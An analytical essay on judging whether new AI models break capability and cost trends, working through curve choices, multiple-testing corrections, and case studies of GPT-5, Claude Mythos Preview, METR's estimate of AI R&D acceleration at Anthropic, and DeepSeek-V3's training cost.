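Reasoning models are the most obvious cause of the change, but even the latest of those dates is before the first ones came out in September 2024. The shape of the fitted curve may explain the mismatch. Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet at the bend, which tends to date the change too early if scores actually jumped. In Epoch AI's later fit with separate lines, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the older one in September 2024, almost nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line is also steeper, and extended backwards it meets the older one in early February 2024.

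### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader comparison that allowed for a jump. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. For each measure it compared eight curves, where y is the score and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
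|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | The rate may change once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
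| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | The rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely by following their noise, and then predict later scores badly. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process until it had used all the data. It calculated errors over several forecast periods but had decided beforehand to use six months as the main one, because that was long enough to be a real forecast and short enough for the limited data.

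The reasoning split predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed both a jump in performance and progress roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch AI got the same result with four different ways of preparing the data, such as using all the main numbered releases instead of only the record-setters. But when it dropped single observations to test the ranking, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the best one, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

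WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained hardest. The acceleration may therefore be real but limited to that kind of work. WeirdML also had only about a year of data before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change there.

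Cross-validation keeps later scores out of each fit, but hindsight can still influence which curves are tested. In June 2024, nobody had a reason to propose separating reasoning models from the rest. Epoch AI's comparison is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about whether a forecaster could have predicted the change.

### Different futures from the same data

Several curves often fit the same history about equally well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a blog post, reanalysed METR's results using four curves for the growth of ability: a straight line (steady exponential growth in time horizons), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted almost equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. On average, the straight line reached a one-month time horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027. They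 reached a 125-year horizon in July 2032 and December 2029, respectively. The curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon.

This is a serious problem for long-range forecasts but a much smaller one for testing the next release, because curves that agree on past data stay close together for the first few months after it. A model released two months after the last data point will usually get a similar result whichever curve is used. A claim that growth has become faster than exponential is harder to test, because it depends on which curve is right, and the data cannot settle that.

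Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued for a slowdown in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because they fitted it directly to the horizons, which gives the longest ones most of the weight, while METR fitted its line to their logarithms. They also measured both errors on the data used for fitting. They presented the result as a warning about fragile forecasts, not as a forecast of their own.

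Later models still provide a test of the fitted curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Leading horizons were a little over an hour and a half at this curve's inflection point in June 2025, so it should level off at roughly three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were not in the data used for the fit, had horizons of about five and twelve hours. Even with METR's wide error bars, that particular curve looks wrong.

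Ge and colleagues' more lasting argument is that a steady exponential may be the product of several S-curves. They proved that multiplying S-curves, each starting later than the one before, can produce nearly exponential growth until the last one levels off. In their account, bigger pretraining runs drove the early growth, and reasoning took over as those gains faded. If so, a long straight trend on a logarithmic scale depends on new methods continuing to arrive on time, which the trend itself doesn't guarantee.

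### Record-setters and relatives

Analysts usually fit trends only to models that set a record when they came out. This keeps small, cheap models from lowering the trend line, but it distorts the data. Scores inflated by luck are more likely to set records, and periods without progress add no data points.

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI on 9 June 2026, slightly above the trend. No model in Epoch AI's data beat that score before 1 September. By then the trend line had reached about 165.2, which put the leading score more than two months behind. This delay did not affect the fit, because the fit includes only models that set a record.

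Releases are not independent either. Of the 13 models behind Epoch AI's reasoning line, 10 came from OpenAI, including closely related pairs such as o3 and o3-pro, or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If one model in a pair scores above the line, the other probably will too. Related models therefore provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, but the formula treats them all as independent. In the invented example, if the eight earlier models carried only as much information as four independent ones, the multiplier would rise from 2.45 to 4.30. A gap of 5.8 points would then be unremarkable even with a spread of 1.5.

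### Searching for a break

Trying every date and reporting the best one is more likely to find a false change than testing a date chosen in advance, because random scatter nearly always bends a line somewhere and a search will find the place where it bends most. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method typically detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when noise was moderate. But when the rate did not change, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

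On real data, the same method found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That is just below the twofold threshold that had been set for counting a change as an acceleration. The date matches Epoch AI's, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since both analyses used much the same scores.

The choice of date can also change the apparent size of a break. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page on Anthropic's version of the index, reports that with Mythos Preview included, the slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.28 times the slope before it, depending on which earlier model marked the break.

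A fair test for a break in a trend has to account for having searched many dates to find it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) do this in *TasteVal*, whose benchmark measures how well models design and interpret AI experiments. At each model's release date, they fitted separate lines to the models before and after it and calculated an F-statistic, which is large when two lines fit much better than one. They kept the largest value. To find out how large it would get by chance, they ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no break.

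They did this for two measures taken from the same experiments. One compares the computing time a model needs to reach a given result with the time a human expert needs. On this measure the largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and fewer than one in a thousand artificial series matched it. The models' advantage doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it. The other measure compares the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time. Its largest F was 7.2, on the same date. That would have easily passed an ordinary 5% test if the date had been fixed in advance, but 12% of the artificial series had an F at least that large, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

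Both findings can be right, because results usually improve more slowly as an experiment uses more computing time. A model that ends up slightly better than the expert may therefore have matched the expert's best result in half the time. The claim that "AI research ability broke from its trend in December 2025" is true for speed, but the evidence doesn't support it for quality.

### Many measures, many alarms

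If an analyst checks a model that is exactly on trend against one 95% interval, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A developer that publishes 20 benchmark results with each release can therefore expect to find a "break" in most releases, even if every model is exactly on trend.

Results on real benchmarks are correlated, since a model that does well on one coding test usually does well on the next. The true chance of at least one false alarm therefore lies somewhere between 5% and 64%, depending on how strong the correlation is. The same arithmetic applies to repeated releases. If 13 successive leading models are all on trend and the tests are independent, there is almost an even chance of at least one false alarm.

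The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each uses a 99.75% interval instead of a 95% one, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. In the example with eight models and a spread of 1.5, the new model would have to be about 9.3 points from the line to fall outside the interval, instead of 4.6. An analyst who names a single index and a single curve before the release can keep the 4.6-point threshold.

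## Choosing the comparison series: GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview

After choosing an index and a curve, an analyst has to decide which earlier models to compare a new one with, such as the same company's models, the best models from any company, or only models of a similar size. This choice mattered a great deal for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview because each was close to one trend and far from another.

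### GPT-5's small step

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to widespread disappointment. The model seemed only slightly better than o3, which was less than four months old, and the name had led people to expect a leap like the one they remembered from GPT-4.

GPT-5 was a small improvement on o3. On the public ECI, by Epoch AI's current estimates, o3 scores 147.1 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gain of 2.9 points. The trend line through the leading reasoning models rises 4.4 points between the two release dates. GPT-5 is almost exactly on that line, and its gain looked small partly because o3 was about a month ahead of the line.

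GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, which scored 126.2 and came out 29 months earlier. At the pace of the older, non-reasoning models, that gain would have taken almost four years, and extending their trend line to August 2025 puts GPT-5 nearly two years ahead of it. However, o3 had already reached 88% of the gain. People who had tried each new model as it came out saw an improvement of only a few points in August, while those who had stayed with GPT-4o saw 21 points at once.

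GPT-5 fits the reasoning line almost perfectly, in part because it is one of the 13 models that Epoch AI used to calculate the line. A fairer test uses only the five leading reasoning models released before GPT-5. A line through their current scores rises 14.4 points a year and predicts a score of 150.5 on GPT-5's release date, which puts GPT-5 about two weeks behind trend. But this test is easy to pass, because with so few models the 90% prediction interval runs from about 146.5 to 154.5. Even a model slightly worse than o3 would have counted as on trend.

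METR's time horizons give much the same result. *The Autonomous Frontier* lists METR's measurements as 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. That is a doubling time of six months, a little faster than METR's original seven-month trend and a little slower than the pace since 2023. METR's revised estimates imply a doubling time of about 137 days between the two models, while the revised trend is 131 days. On both sets of estimates, GPT-5 was close to what people would have predicted by extending METR's chart, though those who had expected a leap had reason to be disappointed.

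### Mythos Preview against earlier Claude models

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its internal version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal scores to the public ones, so a point on the AECI is not equivalent to a point on the ECI.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it published a line fitted to its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, or about 1.13 a month. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of trend (5.8 / 1.13 = 5.1). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above, or less than one month ahead.

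Some writers got a bigger number from the same index and said that Anthropic had made about eight months of progress in two. They used the slope ratio, which is the trend's slope after a chosen break divided by its slope before it. Anthropic had published two such ratios with Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The writers multiplied 4.28 by the two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which gives about eight and a half months.

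The two ratios look very different, but most of the difference comes from the length of time over which they spread the gain. If a single new model lies above the old line, and the new line starts from the old one at the break, then

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of trend) / (months since the break).

If a model is five months ahead of trend, the ratio is about 3.6 if the break was two months earlier, at Opus 4.6, and about 2.2 if it was 4.4 months earlier, at Opus 4.5. Applying the formula in reverse to Anthropic's ratios of 4.28 and 1.86 gives leads of roughly six and a half and four months. These are broadly similar to the later figure of five months, but don't match it exactly because Anthropic had fitted different lines.

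The formula also shows why a large slope ratio is a poor forecast. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, it would have been three months ahead of trend instead of five, and the ratio from Opus 4.6 would have fallen from 3.6 to 1.8. The number of months ahead of trend is a steadier measure, and readers are less likely to take it to mean that the next two months will bring another eight months of progress.

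### Catching up with OpenAI

Comparing Claude models only with one another leaves out other companies' models. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, tried to convert the AECI scores to the public scale and got about 161 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's trend line gives 159.5 for the announcement date, so on this conversion the model was a little over a month ahead of the industry trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz summarised Naam as concluding that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, while the industry as a whole had not accelerated.

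The public scores of other Claude models support the first part of this:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points from industry trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | −4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | −5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | −3.8 |
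| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |

The four Claude models before Mythos Preview averaged about four points below the industry line. Mythos Preview's score of 161 is 1.5 points above the line, so it is about 5.5 points above Claude's usual position, or nearly five months of progress. Naam's conversion is therefore consistent with Anthropic's own figure for how unusual Mythos Preview was among Claude models. The only thing it adds is that Anthropic had previously been behind the industry trend.

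Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputed that the conversion was meaningful. It does have clear weaknesses. Epoch AI did not publish an official score for Mythos Preview, so the score of 161 is not an independent measurement. A reader noted under Todd's post that Naam's chart and Anthropic's use the same underlying data. Todd had also heard that 161 was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Correcting the error would bring Mythos Preview even closer to the industry trend.

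Mowshowitz thought the comparison with other companies was meaningful but the wrong one for judging a trend break. He reasoned that Mythos Preview presumably shares the weaknesses that made earlier Claude models score low on the ECI. If it scores well anyway, something has changed, and people should expect more from the next Claude.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) identifies one of these weaknesses. Relative to their general scores, Claude models have consistently done better on software engineering and worse on mathematics, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model completes many steps on its own, while the top of the public index depends more on mathematics. If so, an improvement mainly in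 coding would look larger on the AECI than on the public index, without either index being wrong.

The right series depends on the question. Someone forecasting Anthropic's next model should give more weight to the Claude series, while someone forecasting the best model from any company should use the industry series. Mythos Preview was only slightly early by the industry series. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7, 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

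### A larger model

Mythos Preview was also larger than the Opus models that made up most of the recent trend. Mowshowitz argued that a larger model should benefit from both its size and the time that had passed, so nobody should be surprised if it lands above a line drawn through smaller models. He did not think the model broke the trend once he accounted for its size, but he thought Anthropic's ability to train a useful model that large was itself "effectively a trend break".

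This makes size a confounder, a second difference between the models that could explain apparently faster progress. If a company's largest models have stayed about the same size for a while, moving to a bigger class can produce a jump. Progress may then continue at the old rate until the company can afford to increase the size again.

After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to research its staff had done without significant help from AI. It acknowledged that this was the part it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the research were sensitive. A research advance and a larger model are compatible explanations, since the advance may have made the larger model worth training.

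The most consequential explanation would be that AI was already speeding up AI research, but Todd thought the speedup was too small to account for the model's lead. In February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. In a later informal poll about Mythos Preview, the average was four times. Greenblatt estimated that the real increase in labour productivity was about 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. At that rate, two months would bring about 2.4 months of progress, far short of the roughly seven needed for a model to end up five months ahead. The 1.6 figure is also for Mythos Preview itself, which could not have contributed much to its own development.

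Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. He did not rule out that models were learning general skills for long tasks, in which case progress on agentic benchmarks would keep accelerating.

### A lead in writing exploits

Anthropic's catching up with OpenAI cannot easily explain the results in computer security, because Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, includes models from several companies. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on this index (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both companies were probably ahead of the trend, Anthropic by more.

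Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known weakness. Finding the weakness is a different skill, and Epoch AI found no suitable benchmark for it that models had not already saturated. It looked instead at the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview. Their number exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May.

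That rise is striking, but spending on the search also rose sharply, because Anthropic's programme for its partners included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same weaknesses on the same budget. The experience of curl, a widely used and heavily audited software library, supports this possibility. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Mythos Preview was therefore well ahead of trend at writing exploits, but it is unknown how far ahead it was at finding vulnerabilities.

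### The models that came next

Later models should score differently depending on whether Mythos Preview's score reflected noise, a jump or a trend break, though smaller models may follow a separate line. The first later model, Opus 4.7, scored near the old Claude line, which fits the idea that Mythos Preview's lead came mainly from its size. But Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up Anthropic's research, because by then the company had been using even an early version of Mythos Preview internally for only about seven weeks. The score also doesn't affect Anthropic's slope ratio, which uses only record-setting models.

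Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was half a point above the public trend. If the converted score of 161 for Mythos Preview is about right, Anthropic's lead over that trend had shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.5 in two months. In computer security, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for the smaller Opus 4.8.

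These results look more like a jump followed by ordinary progress than the start of a much faster trend. But they cover only two months and only the models that Anthropic chose to release. In November, an outside group published an analysis that also included unreleased models.

### METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal models

METR spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

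In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate of progress. But he thought the later internal models ruled this out, because they keep moving further from the old trend. They also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from Anthropic's earlier published figure of 1.7.

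Other reasonable choices of method would have given METR an estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate applies to scores on well-specified tasks.

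METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against bigger training runs explaining the whole acceleration, though they could still explain Mythos Preview's own lead. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. That is compatible with Todd's argument that AI could not have contributed much to Mythos Preview. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

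Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. The published AECI scores show only that an acceleration probably happened, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about what caused it.

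It is not even clear from those scores what shape the acceleration had. The pseudonymous forum writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview fitted the data quite well if the slope also increased afterwards, to 1.63 times its earlier value. A rough calculation shows why this is hard to tell from a doubled rate of progress. Using the 13.6-point line from April, each explanation predicts these gaps at the end of the month shown, except that the April figures are for the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview:

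| Explanation | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 5.8 points, then the old rate | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Jump of 5.8 points, then 1.63 times the old rate | 5.8 | 10.7 |

Under all three explanations, Mythos Preview would have had nearly the same score in April. By October, the score expected from a jump followed by a return to the old rate was almost five points below the nearer alternative, but the other two were still only about 1.5 points apart. That gap is about the same as the difference dprkay noticed between public Claude models and what appear to be their internal versions.

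Size also complicates the later data. dprkay's line through the Opus models alone rises by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. If both trends continued, Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, but larger models are unlikely to stay behind smaller ones for long. The Opus line may be steep because of distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If Opus models were catching up because they were trained on Mythos outputs, their slope is a temporary effect of the jump.

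### One acceleration for each company

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), responded to METR's findings in November 2026 by looking at each company separately. The post attributes the industry's 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, whose models then led for so long that the company's trend and the industry's became almost the same. On this account, Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Anthropic then caught up because it had been improving slightly faster to begin with.

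If so, each company doubled its pace once, and the leading edge of AI did not double its pace twice to reach four times the original trend. nostalgebraist therefore asked why large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, the cause of OpenAI's acceleration, should not also explain Anthropic's a year later. Nobody had credited AI coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents then were not good enough.

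Epoch AI's public scores support much of this account. OpenAI's models gained just under 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, its last leading non-reasoning model, and almost 16 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's best models gained about 12 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then gained 13 to 14 a year until Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, so there is no sign that their rate of improvement doubled in 2024. The rate was about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.

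However, that last figure depends heavily on Fable 5. If the series ends with Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days earlier, Anthropic's rate since Sonnet 4.5 is about 16 points a year, not much faster than before. The public scores therefore fit a late acceleration at Anthropic only slightly better than they fit a jump from a new class of model. The internal scores are better evidence for a lasting change of pace.

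Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of a late start works only if Anthropic did not scale up this kind of training until months later. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is what one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up, but it does not rule out that AI had begun to speed up research.

Future models should help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic was late to scale up reinforcement learning, its progress should settle at the new rate, much as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is now doing a growing share of the research, Anthropic's trend should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI's should steepen again.

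## Cost curves as the baseline: DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The disputes over GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview were about scores. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, scored about as well as American models already on sale, but people were startled by how little DeepSeek appeared to have spent on it. A trend in scores cannot show whether such low spending was unusual, so the baseline has to be a cost curve, which shows how the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls over time.

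To build a cost curve, an analyst chooses a level, such as GPT-4's score on some benchmark, and finds the cheapest model that had reached it by each date. The next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of those costs. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

cost(t) = cost(0) / r^t,

so a model that only matches the old one should be r^t times cheaper. A model that costs k times less than the curve gives for its date is log k / log r years ahead of trend. If costs fall fourfold a year, for example, a model at half the expected cost is six months ahead.

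Epoch AI applied this method to the prices that companies charge, using six benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on these questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The factor ranged from 9 to 900 for other benchmarks and scores, so a claim that a price is on trend means little unless it specifies the benchmark and score.

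### Training cost, price and cost per task

Training cost is what a developer spends to make a model. It falls when better methods need less computation and when computation gets cheaper. The price per token also depends on the model's size, the competition the company faces and the profit it wants. The cost of a completed task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. This cost can rise while prices fall, because reasoning models use so many tokens.

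Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, calculates cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, by the number of tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% and left its other prices unchanged. But Artificial Analysis found that the average task cost $3.76, 20% more than with Fable 5, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

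That comparison is between models of different capability, since Fable 5.1 scored 66 and Fable 5 scored 62. At a lower effort setting, Fable 5.1 scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. The cost of reaching Fable 5's level had therefore fallen by at least 13%, even though the cost of using Anthropic's best model had risen.

### The six-million-dollar figure

DeepSeek (2024) described V3 as a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at low precision and kept the chips calculating while they exchanged data. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

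The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for later training. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It trained the model on its own cluster, so this figure is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost rather than its actual spending.

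DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries. V3's later training drew on a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, and the figure presumably excludes the cost of making that model too. Amodei pointed to reports that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, worth roughly $1 billion. If those reports are correct, the V3 run used about 4% of the company's chips of that generation.

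The reported number of chip-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to estimate that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours. This is evidence against claims that DeepSeek's training departed from the scaling laws. It is weaker evidence that the company reported everything correctly because, as Amodei noted, outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek used.

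### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by adding reinforcement learning to V3. R1's results were similar to those of OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January, wiping out close to $600 billion in market value, which NBC DFW reported as the biggest drop ever for an American company. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in Broadcom, another chip company, fell by more than 19%.

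By then the cost of training V3 had been public for a month, though many investors may have just heard of it. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer.

Many people compared DeepSeek's $6 million, the cost of one training run, with the entire budgets of American companies, which were spending billions. Comparing like with like gives ratios far below the hundreds that this implied. Amodei guessed that the largest American developers had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train.

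It was also unclear why cheaper training should reduce demand for chips. Amodei argued that companies spend whatever they save on training smarter models, so better methods lead them to buy more computation. An investor could reasonably have doubted this, but the cost of V3 could not settle how much companies would spend in the future.

R1 could not be compared with an earlier cost curve, because the first reasoning models were only four months old and OpenAI had not said what they cost. Amodei thought R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed, because developers had so far spent little on this kind of training and small increases still brought large gains. He expected that, for a while, several companies would be able to produce good reasoning models. His reasoning explains R1 well enough, but it only gives a reason to expect cheap imitations of o1 in general, without indicating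 a price or date.

### The "on trend" argument as a formula

Amodei's argument about V3 is more exact. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and his reasoning amounts to

expected saving = r^t × q,

where r is the annual decline in cost, t is the number of years between the models and q is an allowance for V3 being weaker. He took the annual decline to be about 4 and the time to be a year. He also judged that V3 was about twofold worse on the scaling curve, meaning that an American company could have matched it with about half the training budget. The expected saving is then 4 × 2 = 8, so V3 would have been on trend even if it had cost an eighth as much as the American models.

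The actual saving is Sonnet's cost divided by $5.576 million. Amodei declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, but rearranging the formula gives the most it could have cost with V3 still on trend. The time between the two models is also uncertain. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay and that DeepSeek had trained V3 one or two months before it, but elsewhere in the essay he described the comparable American models as 7 to 10 months older than V3.

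The table uses his allowance of 2 throughout. The annual rate of 1.68 is an older estimate he also mentioned, from his team's 2020 paper.

| Annual decline | Time between models | Expected saving | Highest cost of Sonnet with V3 on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months | 8.0 | $45 million |
| 4 | 9 months | 5.7 | $32 million |
| 4 | 7 months | 4.5 | $25 million |
| 1.68 | 12 months | 3.4 | $19 million |
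| 1.68 | 9 months | 3.0 | $16 million |

If Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 cost 5.4 times less. In that case, V3 was more than three months behind trend using Amodei's original numbers. With a gap of nine months between the models instead of twelve, it was almost exactly on trend. With the nine-month gap and the older rate of cost decline, it was about fourteen months ahead. If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 was on trend only with Amodei's original numbers. At the older rate, V3 was ahead of trend for almost any cost that "a few $10M's" could mean.

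The older rate is a poor baseline for V3, however. It comes from image recognition, where the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold by 2019. It also excludes savings from cheaper hardware. It is useful mainly for showing how much the verdict depends on the rate chosen.

### Objections and replies

Amodei introduced the rate of 4 as a guess a month after V3 came out, so he could have chosen it to fit the release. But public estimates from 2024 support a similar figure. Anson Ho and colleagues had found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of 2.83 a year. Epoch AI had estimated that hardware improvements increased the computation a dollar buys by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.7 to 4.0, which anyone could have calculated before V3 appeared.

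The hardware factor may not belong in the calculation, since DeepSeek and Anthropic trained their models within a year of each other and might have used the same generation of chips. Using only the factor of 2.83 and nine months, the expected saving is 4.4-fold, so V3 was on trend only if Sonnet cost less than $24 million to train.

The allowance for quality is harder to defend. Amodei was comparing V3 with his own company's model, and called the factor of 2 generous to DeepSeek. Yet Epoch AI lists V3 at 57% on GPQA Diamond and Sonnet at 56%. V3 was also ahead of the original GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Without the allowance, a fourfold fall in cost per year over nine months gives an expected saving of only a factor of 2.8, and the most Sonnet could have cost falls to $16 million.

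Amodei would presumably reply that Sonnet remained much better at practical programming, which these tests hardly measure. DeepSeek conceded that V3 was slightly behind Sonnet on engineering tasks. Some allowance for this gap seems fair, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it should be a factor of 2.

Anthropic could have removed much of the uncertainty by publishing what Sonnet cost. Amodei also had reasons to want V3 to look ordinary, because he ran a competing company and wrote the essay to defend limits on chip exports to China. The generous allowance and the full year both favoured his conclusion. But he accepted DeepSeek's $6 million figure at face value, even though hidden costs would have made V3 less unusual and strengthened his case.

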